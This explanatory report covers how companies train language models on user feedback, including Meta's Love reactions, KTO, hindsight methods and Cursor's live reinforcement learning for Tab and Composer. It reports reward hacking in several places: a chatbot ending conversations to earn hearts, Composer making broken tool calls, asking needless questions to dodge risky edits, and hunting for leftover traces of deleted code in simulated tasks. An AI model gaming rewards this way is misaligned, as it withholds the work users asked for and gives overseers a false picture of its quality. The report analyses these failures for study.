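A score of 0.5 means even odds in the training data, so the true odds are 1 to 111 and the true chance is about 0.9%. A score of 0.9 means a true chance of about 7.5%. The conversion never changes which of two replies scores higher, so the raw scores can still be used to rank replies.

A more serious problem is that the training data counted every reply without a heart as a negative example, even though a missing heart doesn't mean the user disliked the reply. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that some replies are also more likely than others to draw a reaction. A warm goodnight message may earn a heart when a correct answer about train times doesn't. A model trained this way partly learns which kinds of reply get hearts, rather than which replies are good.

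The scores did, however, predict hearts well. On later conversations, a randomly chosen Loved reply scored higher than a randomly chosen reply that was not Loved about 85% of the time. The team also scored the replies of ten versions of the chatbot to the same 10,000 prompts, and the average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with Love rates in past A/B tests. None of those ten versions had been trained directly to earn hearts, so the test did not show whether the scores would remain reliable once a model was optimised for high scores.

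### What the extra hearts cost

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model wrote four replies and learned from the best-scoring one, with a penalty for diverging too far from the original model. Separate reward models scored replies for helpfulness, safety and Love, each with its own set of prompts. The weights on helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 in all three versions, while the weight on Love was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

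Real users then tried all three versions in an A/B test, with at least a million prompts for each. The table shows how Love reactions changed in that test, along with the team's other measurements.

| Weight on Love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Unsafe replies to adversarial prompts | Needless refusals | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% | 0.72% |
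| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% | 2.8% |

A million prompts at the baseline rate produce only about 1,000 hearts, so the smaller gain is uncertain. The team calculated that the true increase was probably between 1% and 19% with the lower weight and between 19% and 37% with the higher one. Meta randomly assigned users to versions, but the calculation treats every prompt as independent. One enthusiastic user can leave dozens of hearts, so these ranges are probably too narrow. With a stricter calculation, the 28% gain would probably still be distinguishable from zero, but the 9.7% gain might not be.

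The helpfulness score fell by about 5% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the scale has no natural zero. Under the formula for converting scores into preferences, the 0.25-point gap between the first and last rows means that Meta's raters would prefer the baseline reply about 56% of the time. That is a modest loss, but it may understate the decline in quality. The Love model was poor at telling accurate replies from inaccurate ones, and the team did not report whether the new versions made more factual mistakes.

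Unsafe replies also became slightly more common, but the increase was no larger at the higher weight. Users rarely put a heart on a refusal, even a valid one, so the Love model scored valid refusals too low. The team tried to filter such cases out of its training data, with little effect, and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

The most visible change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

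The version with the highest Love weight also began to overuse sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!". When one user typed gibberish, it wished them well and said goodbye turn after turn. People often use a heart to close a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Both versions trained on Love asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

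The team chose Love reactions as a signal because they correlated with continued use, but a chatbot trained to earn them started ending conversations for no reason, which is a form of reward hacking. Han and colleagues suggest a fix they had not tested, which is to reward a reply likely to earn a Love reaction only if it also scores well on helpfulness. This would let the chatbot say goodbye when the user is leaving but not after a greeting.

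Nie and colleagues, also at Meta, decided not to use models of thumbs-up as rewards in reinforcement learning. They found that users tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a character's useful clarifying questions, so the model favoured long replies over questions. Users also gave a thumbs-up at the end of conversations, where flattery is common. Some topics attracted more positive ratings than others, so the model could score a reply by its topic rather than its quality. It also gave too much weight to the user's mood earlier in the conversation.

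The team therefore used predictions of whether the user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation only as extra scores when choosing replies for the model to imitate. A failed release had also made the team more cautious. A reward model trained on user traffic rated the twelfth version's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. But in the A/B test, active users' engagement with the characters fell by 2.9%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, had rated the new version's replies higher only 43.7% of the time. The team now treats a large gap between the two models' results, or an unusually high result from either, as a warning that the model has learned to produce replies that score well instead of replies that users like.

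### Learning from single thumbs

Reward models usually learn from people's choices between two replies to the same prompt, but chatbot users normally get only one reply, so a thumbs-up doesn't show how the user would have rated a different one. If one user rates a wedding toast and another rates a recipe, for example, the ratings don't compare two toasts or two recipes.

A reward model can still learn from such ratings. Han and colleagues took a public collection of paired replies, threw away one reply from each pair, and labelled the other good or bad. A reward model trained on these single replies was about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two replies than a model trained on the full pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples.

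Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, go further and train the chatbot on single ratings without a separate reward model. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, is easiest to understand as a change to an earlier one, direct preference optimization (DPO). Both measure how much more likely a reply has become during training:

*r* = log(probability of the reply under the model in training / probability under the starting model).

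DPO trains on pairs of replies, one chosen and one rejected. The loss for each pair is −log σ(β(*r* of the chosen reply − *r* of the rejected reply)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) and β controls how strongly the difference in *r* counts. Training reduces this loss by making the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

KTO has no rejected reply to compare with, so it uses a reference point, *z*:

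- loss for a liked reply = λ_liked × [1 − σ(β(*r* − *z*))]
- loss for a disliked reply = λ_disliked × [1 − σ(β(*z* − *r*))]

The two λ values set how much each kind of rating counts. Suppose both are 1, β is 0.1, *z* is 1, and *r* for the wedding toast is 5. If the man had liked the toast, the loss would be 0.40. Because he disliked it, the loss is 0.60, and training reduces the loss by making the toast less likely.

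The reference point, *z*, represents how much more likely replies have become in general. To estimate it with little compute, the training program pairs each prompt in a batch with the reply to a different prompt, averages *r* over these mismatched pairs, and uses zero if the average is negative. If training just makes all cheerful text more likely, *r* rises for a cheerful reply that someone liked, but *z* rises too, so the loss barely improves. To reduce the loss further, training has to make the reply more likely as an answer to that particular prompt.

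KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that losses typically weigh more than gains of the same size. KTO keeps the reference point, but by default it gives likes and dislikes equal weight. When one kind is rarer, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weights that make likes count for 1 to 1.5 times as much as dislikes in total. In the Google coding chat described earlier, negative messages were about seven times as common as positive ones, so a company following this recommendation would give each positive message about 7 to 10.5 times the weight of a negative one.

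In tests on models with 1 billion to 30 billion weights, KTO matched or beat DPO. It also worked with unbalanced data. When the researchers discarded 90% of the liked replies for one 7-billion-weight Llama model, leaving one for every ten disliked, KTO still did better than DPO trained on all the pairs.

The experiment closest to using real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings kept only one reply per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. GPT-4 preferred the KTO-trained model's answers to the original example answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for a model trained with DPO on all the pairs. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so the result shows that KTO can do about as well as DPO with much less data, but not that it is better.

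These labels came from existing comparison data, and Ethayarajh and colleagues counted every preferred reply as liked and every rejected one as disliked. Real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from a small and unusual group of users. The researchers did not deploy their models, and they write that tests in real-world settings are still needed.

KTO is useful for noisy ratings because the curve σ flattens at both ends, so a reply whose *r* is far from the reference point barely changes the weights. For example, if a user mistakenly clicks thumbs-up on a terrible answer that already has a very low probability under the model, the rating has little effect. But a rare, correct rating that contradicts the model's usual behavior can also have little effect. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes an alternative, Binary Classifier Optimization, which trains the model as if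 it were classifying replies as liked or disliked. Its loss stays steep when the model is badly wrong, so surprising ratings, including mistaken ones, change the model more.

When ratings conflict, KTO with equal weights favours the reply that most ratings support, so it does not correct for some users rating more often than others.

*ToolRec* (2026) adapts KTO to a product that suggests queries to users of an on-device assistant. It trains on clicks, but treats missing clicks more cautiously than Meta's Love model treats missing hearts. Each suggestion gets two weights, one based on the user's behaviour and one on its usefulness to the system. Training uses the larger weight if the user clicks the suggestion and the smaller if the user ignores it, so an ignored suggestion counts heavily only when both weights are high. The developers tested each model on 5% of live traffic. However, a suggested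 query is much shorter than a chatbot's reply, and a click on it is easier to interpret than a thumbs-up.

### Rewriting a reply after a complaint

A company can learn from a thumbs-down that a user disliked a reply, and from a message like "Way too long" it can also learn what to change. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction, which uses such messages to improve a model's replies.

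Jin and colleagues first used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat. About 27% opened a conversation, 40% made a new request, 27% tried again with some feedback, 5% tried again without any, and 1% expressed satisfaction. More than a third of follow-up messages therefore contained feedback. *WildReward* (2026), which trains a reward model on the same collection, found explicit feedback in only about 18% of follow-up messages. Jin and colleagues defined feedback more broadly, counting, for example, a request for 20 more ideas with the instruction "make them creative".

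In the first method, the model uses the user's follow-up to write an improved version of its earlier reply. It then trains on the pair with DPO, with the improved version as the preferred reply and the earlier one as the rejected reply. The prompt also includes a short profile of the user's tastes, which the model writes from that person's messages. The man's profile might include his preference for short texts.

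The second method also works for requests without any follow-up. The model generates 64 replies to a request, and a reward model scores them using the user's profile. The highest- and lowest-scoring replies form a pair for DPO.

Jin and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and tested it on the last five conversations of each of 100 WildChat users, which they had set aside. OpenAI's o3 model compared each new reply with ChatGPT's original, taking the user's preferences into account. The table shows how often the new replies won, along with results on AlpacaEval 2.0, which has no information about individual users.

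| Training | Test on WildChat users | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original Llama | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| New replies written without the follow-up | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites based on the follow-up | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Best and worst of 64, general reward model | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Best and worst of 64, reward model with user profile | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Most of the improvement came from training on new replies to the same requests, which raised the win rate on WildChat users by about 14 points. Using what users wrote in their follow-ups added about 6 more points, but only half a point on AlpacaEval. The follow-ups therefore helped mainly when the test took individual tastes into account.

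The automated judge may have undervalued the follow-ups, a bias that Don-Yehiya and colleagues found in their own tests. Jin and colleagues also had ten people compare replies, and these people preferred the two methods' replies to the original Llama's 73% and 74% of the time. But this comparison did not include the versions trained without follow-ups or profiles, so it doesn't show how much the users' words contributed.

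Filtering the data contributed more to the improvement than the users' follow-ups did. Jin and colleagues discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original, along with pairs that seemed to come from poor prompts. Without this filter, the gain on WildChat users shrank from about 23 points to 2.5. User feedback therefore helped little until the reward model, which was trained on other people's preferences, had removed much of it. Training on conversations from 1,268 users also produced a better model than training on the same amount of data from ten heavy users.

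WildChat's replies came from OpenAI's models, and the team did not want to train Llama on them, so it kept the users' messages and had Llama write new replies. This may have weakened the feedback, because the users' complaints were about the original replies. If ChatGPT's toast was 600 words and Llama's was 200, the complaint "Way too long" would push Llama towards a toast that is far too short.

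The team also tested the rewriting method on maths. No public collection of real complaints about maths answers was available, so the team simulated users who pointed to the first wrong step without correcting it. Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. But the simulated users relied on expert labels of which steps were wrong, and a student who needs help with a proof usually can't find the mistake as reliably.

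### Learning from hindsight

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the follow-up without writing a new reply at all. Their method relies on the model's ability to respond to a complaint once the complaint is in its context. They add the user's next message to the original prompt, label it as a future message, and calculate how likely each token of the original reply would have been with that hint. The training signal for each token is

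*A* = log P(token | conversation and follow-up) − log P(token | conversation).

Training makes the token more likely if *A* is positive and less likely if *A* is negative. The researchers call this self-distillation, because the model's predictions with the hint serve as the training signal for the same model without it.

For the user who asked for a yes or no on whether water is wet and got a full sentence, suppose the model gives "YES" a probability of 70% and a comma after it 60% without the complaint in its context. With the complaint, these become 90% and 10%. The signal is log(0.9/0.7), or about +0.25, for "YES" and log(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8, for the comma. Training therefore keeps the answer and makes the rest of the sentence less likely. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole reply, including the correct part.

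Messages that aren't feedback also have little effect with this method. When a user asked for an email to a colleague and then asked what 27 times 4 is, the second message hardly changed the probabilities of the words in the email, so the signal was close to zero. When a user instead asked for a more formal version, informal words such as "Hey" got strongly negative signals.

If a company trains a shared model on such a request, the emails it writes for other people may become more formal too. The method also depends on how the model interprets the follow-up. If a user confidently insists on a wrong figure and the model treats it as correct, training will make the model more likely to give that figure. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not by itself distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to steer the model.

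They tested it on 14,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected for containing feedback, and then on 14,000 chosen at random. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Benchmark | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
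| ArenaHard (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Training on the selected conversations produced small but consistent gains. With random conversations, most of the improvement disappeared, and the maths and coding score fell slightly. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved much more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but got worse at maths and coding. Two versions of another open model, Olmo 3, mostly gained a point or less.

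Kleine Buening and colleagues compared their method with only one other training method, plain imitation of the logged replies, which did badly. They did not compare it with DPO, KTO or the rewriting method on the same conversations, so their results do not show which method makes the best use of a follow-up.

The researchers also tested whether a model could adapt to one person. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, Qwen3-4B's replies beat those of the untrained version more than 85% of the time, and after 200 exchanges more than 95%. But a single language model both played the user and judged the replies. Real users are less consistent, and they rarely comment on style after every answer.

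### Live tests and fresh data

Jin and colleagues and Kleine Buening and colleagues both worked with fixed logs of users reacting to other models. Neither group tested its trained models on live users. A log can show how someone responded to a 600-word toast, but not whether that person would prefer the new version's 250-word one. Jin and colleagues expect much larger gains if a deployed model keeps learning from users' reactions to its own replies.

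Meta has some evidence from live use that training on recent conversations helps. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same checkpoint, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, active users engaged 10.6% more with the copy trained on newer prompts, and 1.6% more users engaged with it. The newer prompts include the latest model's replies, so training can correct its current habits. The comparison isolates the effect of newer prompts, though more engagement is not necessarily better for users.

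Reward models also go out of date. A Meta reward model trained on comparisons collected up to 23 September 2024 agreed with the paid raters 72.5% of the time on its most recent batch of data. On the next batch, dated 18 October, it agreed only 57.2% of the time, not far above chance. Adding the October comparisons to the training data raised agreement on that batch to 72.1% and hardly affected accuracy on the older ones. If raters' choices or the conversations they judge change that much in less than a month, a company that updates its model only twice a year will spend most of the time training against outdated judgements. At the other extreme, Cursor trains on live traffic every few hours.

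## Cursor's updates every few hours

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has the fastest training loop any company has publicly described. SpaceX acquired it in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026) and has since renamed the editor Grok Build, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). The published results predate the acquisition and cover Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, and Composer, an agent that carries out whole tasks.

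### When to show a suggestion

The Tab model runs every time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. Wrong suggestions are distracting, and the programmer's next action is sometimes impossible to predict, so the model also has to learn when to suggest nothing.

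One solution is a separate filter. In 2022 GitHub Copilot used a small statistical model to calculate a score from 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains that Cursor preferred to train the Tab model instead, because the model already had a detailed internal representation of the code.

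They used a policy gradient, a type of reinforcement learning. A policy gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Here the policy is the Tab model, the situation is the state of the code, and the actions are all the suggestions the model could make, including none. The model chooses partly at random, each choice earns a reward *R*, and training moves the weights in the direction

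average of *R* × ∇ log π(action | situation),

where π is the probability that the model gave to the action it took. The term ∇ log π is the direction in which the weights would have to change to make that action more likely. A positive reward moves the weights in that direction and a negative reward moves them the opposite way.

In a simplified example from Jackson and colleagues, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

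0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

| Chance of acceptance | Reward from 100 suggestions | Expected reward for each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 × 0.75 − 90 × 0.25 = −15 | −0.15 |
| 25% | 25 × 0.75 − 75 × 0.25 = 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 60 × 0.75 − 40 × 0.25 = +35 | +0.35 |

Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only if the probability of acceptance is above 25%. The model never has to output this probability. In situations where programmers accept only one suggestion in ten, the penalties outweigh the rewards, so training gradually makes such suggestions rarer. Cursor chooses the threshold when it sets the rewards. With 0.9 for an accepted suggestion and −0.1 for a rejected one, the threshold would be 10%, and programmers would see more wrong guesses.

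Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of a suggestion. Otherwise, a model can get a high acceptance rate by suggesting little more than closing brackets. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a similar problem with the original Copilot, where focusing on acceptance rates could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts the suggested characters that programmers accept and keep.

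The new Tab model, released in September 2025, made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its accept rate was 28% higher. If programmers used the editor as often as before, they accepted about as many suggestions, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, 300 accepted suggestions out of 1,000 would have become 303 out of 790, and rejected suggestions would have fallen from 700 to 487. The main benefit was therefore fewer interruptions. Jackson and colleagues do not say how they compared the two models, or whether anything besides the training method had changed.

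The method also produces no feedback when the model shows no suggestion. If the model almost never makes suggestions in a certain situation, Cursor can't find out whether programmers would now accept them.

### Why the data has to be fresh

The policy gradient formula is valid only for on-policy data, which means the logged suggestions must come from the version of the model that Cursor is training. After a single update, the existing log contains suggestions from the previous version.

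Suppose Tab often suggests a whole function when a programmer has typed only its name, and programmers reject nine in ten of these suggestions. An update then limits these suggestions to clearer cases, where programmers would accept half. If Cursor trained on the old log again, the earlier rejections would push the model to drop the useful suggestions too.

Cursor therefore releases each new checkpoint to users and collects their reactions before it trains the next one. In 2025, releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles 400 million requests a day, or 25 to 33 million in that time, but many of them lead to no suggestion and Cursor can't train on all users' data.

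### Composer's five-hour cycle

In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described how Cursor had extended the loop to Composer, an agent that can read files, edit code and run commands. Cursor could release a new version of Composer as often as every five hours to people who used Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model.

In each cycle, the editor first records how users respond to the current checkpoint. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions, and its software converts them into rewards. The training program then calculates how to adjust all the model's weights. Cursor releases the new checkpoint only if it doesn't do significantly worse than the current one on a set of tests. These include CursorBench, which Cursor builds from its own engineers' coding sessions.

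Deployment also has to be fast. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast interview about Composer 2, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks says a full copy of the model is about a terabyte. A training step changes only some of the weights noticeably, so Cursor can send a file of just the changes, which is perhaps 20 times smaller. Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, says the live loop uses the same technology.

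The tests are useful only if their answers stay out of the training data. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says the company accidentally trained that later model on an old copy of its own code, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the live loop increased the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28%. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and latency, the time users had to wait, by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not give the starting rates, the number of users or the margins of error. If these are relative changes and 60 of every 100 edits stayed in the code before, about 61 would stay afterwards.

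The gain is small but could still be valuable for a product with so many users. Its cause is less clear. Users may have complained less partly because they got their answers sooner. An agent can also raise the share of its edits that survive by avoiding difficult edits, without getting better at them, and Composer did learn to do this at one point.

### Why each update needs so many users

Live feedback is noisy. A programmer may delete a good edit after changing the plan for the project, or keep a poor one because they want to finish work for the day. This noise averages out only over many interactions, since cutting the random error to a tenth takes 100 times as much data.

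A real user's request produces only one attempt, so a failure may mean that the model did badly or that the task was very hard. Simulated training has less of this problem because the training program can give the model the same task 16 or even 128 times and compare the attempts. If 12 of 16 succeed, the task is clearly manageable, and the four failures show what to avoid. Cursor makes up for having only one attempt per request by using large batches of interactions.

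Using only fresh data also leaves the training chips idle for long periods while users generate the next batch, so Cassano describes the live loop as "pretty inefficient." In simulated training, Cursor keeps the chips busy by letting the model train on attempts from slightly older versions of itself.

Live training can't create a good agent from scratch either, because people would stop using a bad one and the feedback would stop. Cursor therefore first teaches the model to reason and use tools in simulations. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes building the model from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, by training it further on code and then on simulated programming tasks. Dzhulgakov describes live training as a final addition to this earlier training.

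### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer works by issuing tool calls, such as commands to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer never received a negative reward for making one. It began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Jackson and colleagues write that it did so deliberately, but the pattern could arise without a plan. Suppose nine in ten attempts at one kind of task fail. Each failure makes similar attempts less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to one, other actions, including broken calls, become more likely, and nothing makes the broken calls less likely again. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

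Another problem was that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on its edits, so it could not lose points for code it hadn't written.

The calculation resembles the one for Tab. If a good edit earned one point, a bad edit lost one and a question earned nothing, the agent would score higher on average by asking whenever an edit was more likely to be bad than good. Tab is meant to hold back in such cases, because a programmer loses little when no suggestion appears. But someone who has asked an agent to fix a bug wants it fixed, so a question is a nuisance if the agent could have found the answer in the code, though it is useful if the request is ambiguous.

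Jackson and colleagues say that, because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to avoid edits never reversed, and that the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply without intervention. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward until the rate stabilised, but it hasn't published the new formula. By contrast, a reward model that Meta trained on thumbs-up ratings undervalued clarifying questions.

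### Which faults users can catch

Cursor argues that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but Jackson and colleagues write that real users are "less forgiving", so each attempted hack serves as a bug report.

The argument works well for faults that users notice quickly. If a programmer asks for a button that exports a spreadsheet and the agent writes one that does nothing, the programmer will probably click it within minutes, and then complain or undo the edit. In a simulation, the same button might pass a badly written test.

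Live tasks also rule out some forms of cheating. Cursor makes simulated tasks by removing a feature from a working program and asking the model to rebuild it. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model sometimes looked for traces of the original instead. In one case it recovered a deleted function's signature (its inputs and outputs) from a leftover cache file. In another it decompiled Java files to reconstruct another company's programming interface. A user who wants a new feature usually has no deleted version for the model to find.

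However, Cursor discovered those tricks with automated monitoring tools, so cheating in a simulation can be detected. The two live examples don't show users catching anything either. Cursor found the needless questions by watching the editing rate, and it doesn't say how it found the broken tool calls. Both may well have annoyed users, but their annoyance didn't lower the reward enough to stop either behaviour.

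Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That is correct, but reward hacking occurs when the reward does not capture what users want.

The argument fails for faults that users can't see. For example, a programmer might ask for a password-reset page, and the agent might write one whose links never expire. The programmer resets a password successfully and keeps the code. The reward is positive, so training makes the same mistake more likely. A simulated task could catch it with a test that tries a week-old link. In the coding sessions described earlier, developers who left nearly all the work to an agent kept more of its code, but that code had more security vulnerabilities.

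Waiting to see whether faults emerge later would conflict with Cursor's need for fresh data. At one version every five hours, feedback that arrives after a month concerns a model about 144 versions behind the current one. That feedback would still help Cursor write better tests, but it would be much less useful for the next update.

Users can spot problems that nobody thought to test for, such as a model's irritating habit of asking questions. Simulated tests are also useful because they can find problems that users would discover only after an attack.

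### Feedback on longer tasks

Most interactions with Composer were still short in March 2026, and Cursor usually received feedback within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for longer and return to the user only every few hours. Feedback would then be less frequent but clearer, because the user would judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit.

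When feedback is rarer, each batch takes longer to fill. An agent that returns to its user every ten minutes can get 30 reactions in five hours, while one that works for five hours straight gets only one. Cassano says Cursor was trying to shorten its cycle at the time but would later have to lengthen it again as tasks grew.

It also becomes harder to tell which step deserved the reward. Suppose an agent spends four hours and 300 tool calls moving a shop's website to a new database, and the user rejects the result because prices now appear without decimals. One early decision may have caused the fault, but a single negative reward counts against the other 299 calls as well.

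For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor added feedback at the step where the model makes a mistake. For example, if the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the training program inserts a hint listing the available tools. The model then learns from its own predictions with the hint, as in the hindsight method in the previous section, but only for that step. Cursor constructs the hint itself, so it doesn't have to wait for a user to complain.

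The method requires identifying the faulty step, which is easy when the software returns a "Tool not found" error but much harder when the agent has misunderstood what the shop sells.

### Later models and other companies

Cursor says little about live training in its later publications. The main text of the Composer 2 report describes training on simulated tasks, with extra rewards for good coding style and communication. The model developed odd habits in this training too. At one point it began leaving long passages of its reasoning in code comments, and at another it used almost nothing but the command line.

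Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2, according to its announcement of the model, which does not mention the live loop. Cassano confirmed in the interview about Composer 2 that Cursor was still running the loop, but the only published results for Composer are for version 1.5. It is therefore unclear how much live training contributed to later versions, or whether Cursor continued it after the acquisition.

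User data has also become important in a slower kind of training. In July 2026, Cursor and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4.5, which they trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including programmers' interactions with agents. Cursor built the model for finance and legal work as well as programming, so what programmers do in the editor now also helps train a general assistant.

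Other companies have published parts of a similar process. GitHub used reinforcement learning to train Copilot's suggestions of a programmer's next edit, but it released several major updates over the months after launch rather than several a day. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* offers an open-source version of the Tab method. This version updates a model on users' accept and reject decisions, then uses an A/B test to check that the acceptance rate has risen before the full release.

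### Whose code Cursor can use

According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company may train on a user's code, prompts and actions in the editor only if a setting called Privacy Mode is off. Cursor's *Privacy and data* adds that the same rule applies to Grok 4.5.

Individual users choose a privacy setting when they create an account. In *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide*, Martisiute (2026) admits to allowing training by accident. For teams, Privacy Mode is on by default, and administrators can prevent members from turning it off.

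As with chatbots, leaving out many business accounts probably skews the data. Someone building an app alone may be happy with an agent that rewrites five files at once. A bank's programmers may need small changes that a colleague can review, but Cursor is less likely to have their feedback.

Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which could solve this problem. But to adapt a version through live training, Cursor would need the organisation's permission to train on its code, and most teams would first have to turn off Privacy Mode.

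## How much user data improves a product, and who benefits

Few companies publish measurements of how much user data improves their products. Apart from Cursor's and Meta's results, most of the detailed measurements come from assistants that companies built for their own staff.

### NVIDIA's staff assistant

NVIDIA's internal chatbot, NVInfo AI, answers questions about topics such as benefits, company policies and the cafeteria menu. It serves more than 30,000 employees, about 800 of whom use it in a given week. A language model called the router sends each question to one of seven specialised components. Another step rephrases the question before the system searches for documents and writes an answer.

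Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025) report in *Adaptive Data Flywheel* that the team collected 729 thumbs-up and 495 thumbs-down ratings in the first three months. They traced 26 of the 495 complaints to the router, which had, for example, sent a question about vacation days in Canada to the component for public holidays instead of the one for company policies. From a review of 250 complaints, they estimated that bad rephrasing caused about 16 more of the 495. The team retrained only the routing and rephrasing steps, which left the causes of the other 91.5% of complaints unaddressed.

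To retrain the router, the team combined 729 questions, apparently those with a thumbs-up, with 32 corrected ones. An automated judge had flagged 140 possible routing errors, but only those 32 were real. The paper reports a 77% error detection rate for the judge, which seems to be a mistake, since 77% is the share of flags that were false alarms. After removing duplicates, the team trained on 60% of the questions and tested on the rest.

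| Router | Accuracy | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, 70 billion weights | 96% | 0.26 seconds |
| Small model, 8 billion weights | 14% | 0.08 seconds |
| Small model with prompt-tuning | 86% | 0.08 seconds |
| Small model with fine-tuning | 96% | 0.08 seconds |

The new router was cheaper and faster than the original but no more accurate. Fine-tuning raised the small model's accuracy by 82 points, but prompt-tuning, which adjusts the model's input rather than its weights, raised it by 72.

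A smaller model also took over the rephrasing. Accuracy rose from 73.8% to 77.5%, and the time fell from 1.9 to 1.1 seconds. The team had only four suitable real examples, so it used a large Llama model to write 5,000 similar ones and kept 500 of them for the test. The gain was about 18 more correct answers on these artificial questions. The chatbot took about 12 seconds to answer a question, so the two changes together shortened the wait by about 8% if its steps run one after another. Shukla and colleagues do not report whether employees gave fewer thumbs-down afterwards.

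### Airbnb and Shopify

Airbnb tested a feedback loop with 40 customer support workers, whose assistant suggests replies to customers. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that these trained staff, rather than customers, labelled more than 5,000 cases during their normal work. They chose the better of two suggested replies, recorded whether they used it and why, rated the documents it was based on, and named any that were missing.

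Airbnb retrained the search models and the model that writes replies. It compared the results with those from an older process, in which people labelled logged conversations in spreadsheets and other tools.

| Measure | Before | Older labelling process | Labels from live work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found in the top 75 results | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Relevant documents among the top 8 | 35.7% | 39.4% | 41.0% |
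| Helpfulness score of replies | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Correctness score of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

The last two rows do not show how much better the writing model became, because those tests also used the improved search. A model that receives the right refund policy will write a better reply even if its weights stay the same.

The advantage of live labels in search also depended on software that discarded inconsistent ones. When the team switched this filter off, the two search figures fell to 67.0% and 39.4%, the same as with the older process. Workers who labelled a case after finishing it did about as well as those who labelled it during the conversation, except at naming missing documents. When the team repeated the training on other models, small and medium ones improved consistently, but the effect on helpfulness was mixed for those with 70 billion parameters.

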